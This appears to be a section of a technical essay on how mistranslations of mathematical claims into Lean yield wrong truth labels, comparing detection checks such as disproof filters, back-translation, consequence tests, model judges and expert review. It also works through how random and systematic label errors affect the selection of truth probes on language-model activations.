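The original claim can be hard to identify. In November 2025 Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, proved a Lean statement of Erdős Problem 124, which had been open for about 30 years. The problem is about which numbers are sums of distinct powers of several given numbers. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, announced the result on a forum for Lean users. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, replied there that Erdős had posed two versions. The harder one appeared in a 1996 paper with three co-authors, and the easier one in two collections of problems that Erdős published alone in 1997. Aristotle had given a short proof of the easier one.

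Bloom thought that Erdős might have miswritten the problem in 1997 but called this speculation. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who explained that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis. The version without it followed from a known result, Brown's criterion, but nobody noticed until Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle on the problem. Tao called this version weaker, but Alexeev described the Lean statement as a faithful version of a stronger form of the conjecture on the problem's web page. Tao and Alexeev may be comparing the Lean statement with different texts, so their descriptions need not conflict.

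Ammanamanchi and colleagues, citing Alexeev's December 2025 post on the Xena Project blog, call the Lean statement a misformalization, but Bloom's account suggests that it was faithful to the problem as Erdős printed it in 1997 and weaker than the 1996 version. The proof supports the label "true" for the 1997 version and no label for the 1996 version. If a language model reads only the words "Erdős Problem 124", its activations may reflect either version, or both. Using the label would require giving the model the full text of the version that Aristotle proved.

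## How far can wrong labels be caught, and how much do the rest matter?

Since the kernel cannot detect an unfaithful translation, anyone collecting labels needs other checks. Researchers have developed several, mostly to keep mistakes out of benchmarks and libraries, but one of them does harm when the aim is to collect labels.

### Checks on the formal statement alone

The harmful filter discards every statement that a prover can disprove. *FormalMATH* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used it to build its collection of problems. After language models had translated the problems and compared the translations with the originals, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 tried to prove the negation of each remaining statement. The filter removed the statements whose negations were proved, 1.6% of the total. This suits a benchmark of problems to be proved, where a disproof means that the translation or the problem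 is wrong.

When used for labelling, the same filter removes every "false" label. In the previous section's example of 1,000 claims, the prover disproved 84 formal statements, of which 27 were mistranslations of true claims. The filter would delete the 57 correct "false" labels along with the 27 wrong ones. A probe that always outputs "true" would then match all the remaining labels.

The filter is still useful for testing a translator. One can translate several hundred textbook theorems and count how many of the translations a prover disproves. The fraction disproved is a lower bound on the translator's error rate, since the prover will miss some false statements and some mistranslations are still true.

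When a disproof contains a counterexample, it also helps to check whether the counterexample refutes the prose statement. For example, $n = 40$ refutes the claim that $n^2 + n + 41$ is always prime. But if a formal version of the extreme value theorem omits the nonemptiness hypothesis, the empty set refutes only the formal version, so the "false" label should be removed.

Another check looks for vacuous statements by trying to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses alone:

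```lean
example (x : ℝ) (h₁ : x > 1) (h₂ : x < 0) : False := by
  linarith
```

If `linarith`, a tactic for linear inequalities, or a stronger prover derives a contradiction from the hypotheses, they cannot all hold, and a proof of the full statement is useless as a label. *FYAN* (Zhao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about two permutations that undo each other and have no moved element in common. The Lean version required that exactly one of the two move each element. But permutations that undo each other move the same elements, so no pair satisfies the hypotheses.

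An example that satisfies all the hypotheses shows that they are consistent, but a failed search for a contradiction does not. The search also raises false alarms for theorems of the form "no x satisfies A and B", because a natural Lean version assumes A and B and concludes `False`.

Neither check detects a formal statement that is true and not vacuous but means something different from the prose, such as the extreme value theorem with swapped quantifiers. Catching this error requires comparing the formal statement with the prose.

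### Translating back into prose

A language model can translate the Lean statement back into ordinary language, so that a model or a person can compare it with the original. Yu and colleagues had several models do this and kept only the statements that all of them approved. Lean's syntax check left 92.4% of the translations into Lean, and the models' check reduced that to 32.7%. The models approved about 30% of the translations of high-school competition problems, but only 4.63% of those from HardMath, a set of university-level problems.

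Back-translation also lets people who can't read Lean help with the review. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) uses it to show mathematics students how the system has interpreted each step of a proof.

Back-translation can miss a difference in meaning when Lean and the textbook use the same words. A model may well translate Lean's `1 / x` as "1/x" without mentioning that Lean sets 1/0 to 0. Zhao and colleagues report a case involving an exercise about the ideals of the ring of 2 × 2 real matrices. The textbook means two-sided ideals, but Lean's `Ideal` means a left ideal when multiplication is not commutative, and this ring has many more of those. The claim that the only ideals are zero and the whole ring is therefore true in the textbook and false in Lean, but a model translating the Lean statement back would probably just write "ideal".

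### Proving two formalizations equivalent

If a trusted formal version exists, Lean can check whether a new translation is equivalent to it by proving that each implies the other. *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) introduced an automatic test of this kind, BEq+. It recognized 48.3% of the correct translations among 3,752 human-labelled pairs. It missed the rest because its short list of proof tactics could not prove them equivalent.

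A stronger prover would not simply fix this. If B is a theorem, then "A implies B" is provable for every A, because B can be proved without using A. Any two theorems are therefore provably equivalent, and so are any two disprovable statements. Poiroux and colleagues restrict the proof search partly to keep unrelated theorems from passing as equivalent. The test works because the restricted search is too weak to prove the theorems from scratch.

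Trusted versions can also be wrong. In the Lean 4 editions of ProofNet that Poiroux and colleagues examined, 118 of the 371 formal statements contained mistakes. New claims usually have no trusted version.

One remaining check is to translate each claim with several systems and run the prover on every version. If it proves one version and disproves another, at least one translation is unfaithful, and the claim should not be labeled yet. This doesn't require proving the versions equivalent, but it misses errors that all the systems make, which could easily include leaving out a condition that mathematicians take for granted.

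### Testing what follows from a statement

Mohammad and Sheikh propose to test a translation by its consequences. Their program mechanically alters the informal claim, for example by dropping a hypothesis or swapping two quantifiers. A language model then writes test statements that should follow from the original claim but not from the altered one, or the reverse. (They call these tests "probes", but the tests don't involve activations.) Another model translates the tests into Lean, and a search of up to 30 seconds looks for a proof that the candidate translation implies each test or that the test implies the candidate.

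In one of their examples, the original claim is that a function continuous on a closed interval is uniformly continuous there. The translation left out "closed", so it implied that $1/x$ is uniformly continuous between 0 and 1, which is false and does not follow from the original claim.

The table compares this method with simpler ones on a benchmark of artificially altered statements. Mohammad and Sheikh set each method so that it wrongly flagged about 3% of faithful statements.

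| Method | Unfaithful statements caught |
|---|---|
| Flag whatever a prover can't prove | 41.2% |
| Back-translation | 58.9% |
| Ask a language model directly | 63.3% |
| Test the consequences | 89.6% |

Suppose these rates held for the translator in their pilot study, which changed the meaning of 19% of claims. Of 1,000 translations, the method would accept 20 of the 190 unfaithful ones and 786 of the 810 faithful ones, so about 2.5% of the accepted translations would be unfaithful.

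That figure is probably too optimistic. The benchmark's errors come from mechanical alterations much like those the method uses to write its tests. The method caught only 66% of errors in the type of an object, and the published counts for the benchmark add up to 2,132 statements, not the stated 2,183. The method's definition of faithfulness also has the problem described above, because it counts a translation as faithful if it is provably equivalent to the versions that competent mathematicians would accept. The extreme value theorem with swapped quantifiers is a theorem, so it meets this definition, although Mohammad and Sheikh themselves present it as unfaithful. Like BEq+, the method relies on its proof searches being too short to prove such theorems outright.

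A separate test on 384 translations with errors made by a language model is more reassuring. The method agreed with expert reviewers almost as well as they agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.77 against 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

### Review by language models

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent comparison with human reviewers in *Beyond Compilation*. They took 227 statements from four university textbooks and accepted a translation if it was well-formed in Lean and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both graded its faithfulness at 9 or 10 out of 10. Their translation program, which could revise its drafts using Lean's error messages, produced a well-formed translation for 87.2% of the statements, and the two models accepted 57.7%.

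Revising statements in response to Lean's error messages was part of the problem. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 well-formed statements, of which the judges rejected 9 (17%). With Lean's error messages, it produced 203, of which they rejected 76 (37%). A program that revises a statement until Lean accepts it will sometimes end up with one that has a different meaning from the original claim.

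Human reviewers checked 116 translations that both judges had accepted and found 111 of them faithful. Acceptance is therefore fairly reliable, with an error rate of about 4%. Rejection is less reliable, since people considered 13 of 67 rejected translations faithful.

Zhang and colleagues added a two-stage review to sort real errors from misjudgments. Claude Opus 5.5, with access to Lean, classified each rejection, and GPT-6.1 Sol checked the classification. People had also judged 69 of the rejected translations, and a majority considered 57 of them unfaithful. The two-stage review found 47 of those 57, so it missed about one in six.

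What a rejection means also depends on the translator. If $e$ is the share of unfaithful translations, $m$ the share of these that a judge accepts and $f$ the share of faithful ones that it rejects, then the share of rejections that are real errors is

$$\frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m) + (1-e)f}$$

With $m = f = 10\%$, 79% of rejected translations are actually wrong if the translator gets 30% of statements wrong, but only 8% are if it gets 1% wrong. The newest models seem to be close to the 1% case. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and the two-stage review found real errors in only four. For labelling, unnecessary rejections mainly reduce coverage and add no wrong labels.

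Asking a model for one overall verdict is not the only option. Zhao and colleagues built an audit, part of their system Fyan, that works in steps:

1. A language model breaks the prose into its logical parts, quoting the source for each, before it sees any Lean.
2. A program cuts both statements into objects, hypotheses and conclusions.
3. The language model pairs the pieces and describes how each pair differs.
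4. The program grades each pair from 0 (mismatch) to 3 (same content), and the statement gets the lowest grade of any pair. A grade of 2 or 3 passes.

A missing hypothesis shows up as an unmatched piece. Zhao and colleagues compared the audit with asking the same model one direct question, using 300 translations, half of which experts had judged inconsistent with their source. They then rechecked all the experts' labels under a stricter rule, which allows only differences that a reader can immediately see don't change the meaning.

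| | Direct question | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' labels: errors caught | 123 of 150 | 131 of 150 |
| Experts' labels: false alarms | 8 of 150 | 39 of 150 |
| Stricter labels: errors caught | 131 of 206 | 160 of 206 |
| Stricter labels: false alarms | 0 of 94 | 10 of 94 |

The audit's advantage is slight when judged by the experts' labels. It failed to produce a usable record for ten translations, which Zhao and colleagues count as rejections. If they had counted those ten as passes, the audit would have caught 124 errors, one more than the direct question, at about twenty times the cost.

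The stricter labels suit a library better than a collection of truth labels. They reclassify 56 "consistent" translations as errors, but 36 of these are equivalent to the source by some argument and would get the right truth label anyway. Of the rest, 8 are not equivalent and 12 depend on something the text leaves unsaid. For example, one exercise states that a normal operator is self-adjoint exactly when all its eigenvalues are real. This can fail in infinite dimensions, but the textbook assumes finite dimension throughout. A truth label for this sentence makes sense only if the assumption is also in the input to the language model being probed.

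When a translation differs acceptably from its source, Fyan can require a Lean proof that the translation implies a version closer to the source. This proof justifies a "true" label, but a "false" label needs a proof that the closer version implies the translation.

### Review by people

Human reviewers often disagree. Pairs of Zhang and colleagues' reviewers gave the same verdict on 70 to 75% of the 69 rejected translations. One translation stated that a nonempty set of real matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Three reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2 points out of 10. Lean defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the hypotheses but lacks the identity matrix. A prover could easily find this counterexample and label the true original claim "false".

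The majority was also wrong at least three times. Checks in Lean showed that one translation the majority had accepted lacked the hypothesis $a \le b$, without which the statement is false. Another required an isomorphism that no group can have, and a third assumed that a series converges absolutely when the source did not. Lean and human reviewers therefore complement each other, since a prover can find odd cases that people overlook and people can tell whether they matter.

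Expert review is slow but not prohibitively expensive. Yu and colleagues employed 12 experts at International Mathematical Olympiad medalist level for 22 days, at $6.89 per statement. They kept 72.09% of the translations that had passed all the automatic checks and rejected the rest as unacceptable. Even after this review, the audit of five benchmarks found simple counterexamples to 55 of the published statements.

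### Random errors make selection slower

No combination of these checks removes every wrong label, but a few wrong labels need not spoil the choice of a probe. Suppose a label in the disagreement set is wrong with probability $e$, regardless of what the claim says or how the probes answer. A candidate that is right with probability $p$ matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

$$p' = p(1-e) + (1-p)e$$

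It follows that $2p' - 1 = (2p-1)(1-2e)$. The earlier formula for the number of labelled statements has $(2p-1)^2$ in the denominator, so the errors multiply this number by

$$\frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}$$

For 1,024 candidates, an accuracy of 90% and a 1% risk of failure, each disagreement set needed 37 statements. That number rises to 57 if 10% of the labels are wrong and to 101 if 20% are wrong. Random errors at these rates can be offset by collecting more labels. At 50%, the labels carry no information, so collecting more doesn't help.

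### Systematic errors can select the wrong probe

Translation errors are unlikely to be random. Wrong "false" labels from dropped conditions would favour a probe that detects whether a statement is true even on the most literal reading, while wrong "true" labels from weakened translations would favour a probe that classifies too many claims as true. If the probed model also does the translating, its misunderstandings may end up in both the labels and the activations.

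In an invented case, 100 of 2,000 labels are wrong. One candidate matches the truth on every statement. A second differs from it on 120 statements, 70 of which have wrong labels.

| | Statements | Truth matches the label | Rival matches the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer, correct label | 1,850 | 1,850 | 1,850 |
| Same answer, wrong label | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Different answers, correct label | 50 | 50 | 0 |
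| Different answers, wrong label | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,900 (95%) | 1,920 (96%) |

The rival beats the truth candidate, although the rival is wrong on 120 statements and the truth candidate is wrong on none. More labels of the same kind make this worse. With ten times as many labels, the disagreement set would have about 1,200 statements, and by Hoeffding's inequality the truth candidate would have less than a one in ten million chance of beating the rival.

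Only 5% of all the labels are wrong here, but 58% of those in the disagreement set are. A perfect truth candidate loses to a rival when more than half of the labels in their disagreement set are wrong. A candidate that is right on only 90% of the set can lose when just over 40% are wrong. The fewer statements the rival and the truth disagree on, the fewer wrong labels it takes for the rival to win. If they disagree on 40 of the 2,000 statements, 21 wrong labels among those 40 are enough, or about 1% of the collection.

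A low overall error rate therefore offers little protection, but it does limit how much wrong labels can change the gap between candidates' scores. Each wrong label in the disagreement set lowers the truth candidate's count of matches by one and raises the rival's by one. If a share $e$ of all the labels is wrong, the difference between two candidates' scores can shift by at most $2e$. With 5% wrong labels, every candidate within 10 percentage points of the leader could still be the best. In the example, the truth candidate is one point behind, so a researcher following this rule would keep it for a closer look.

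### Where to spend human review

That closer look should go to the disagreement set, the 120 translations on which the two candidates differ, because errors in the other 1,880 labels can't change the winner. At Yu and colleagues' price, having experts check those 120 would cost about $830, compared with about $13,800 for all 2,000. The truth candidate wins the disagreement set by 120 to 0 if reviewers correct the 70 wrong labels, and by 50 to 0 if they only discard them.

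With more than two finalists, the most useful statements to check are those that divide them evenly. If four of eight finalists classify a statement as true and four as false, 16 of the 28 pairs disagree on it.

Reviewers should check every statement in the set, or a random sample, without seeing the probes' answers. If they checked only the labels that contradict the probe they expect to win, they would correct the errors that hurt it and leave the ones that help it. A sample may be enough, because if 30 randomly chosen translations contain no error, the error rate in the set is probably under 10%, well below the rate at which the wrong probe would win.

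The review does not have to be perfect either. Suppose reviewers miss one in six of the 70 bad translations, as Zhang and colleagues' two-stage review did, and mistakenly discard a third of the 50 good ones. The truth candidate still wins by about 33 to 12. But the reviewers' mistakes may favour the rival too. Someone who overlooks a missing $a \le b$ in the Lean statement may also believe a false prose claim that lacks the same condition, which would favour a probe for "a human would say true". Running a prover on the reviewed statements again, with instructions to look for extreme cases such as zero, the empty set or identical points, would catch some of these mistakes without relying on the same human judgment.
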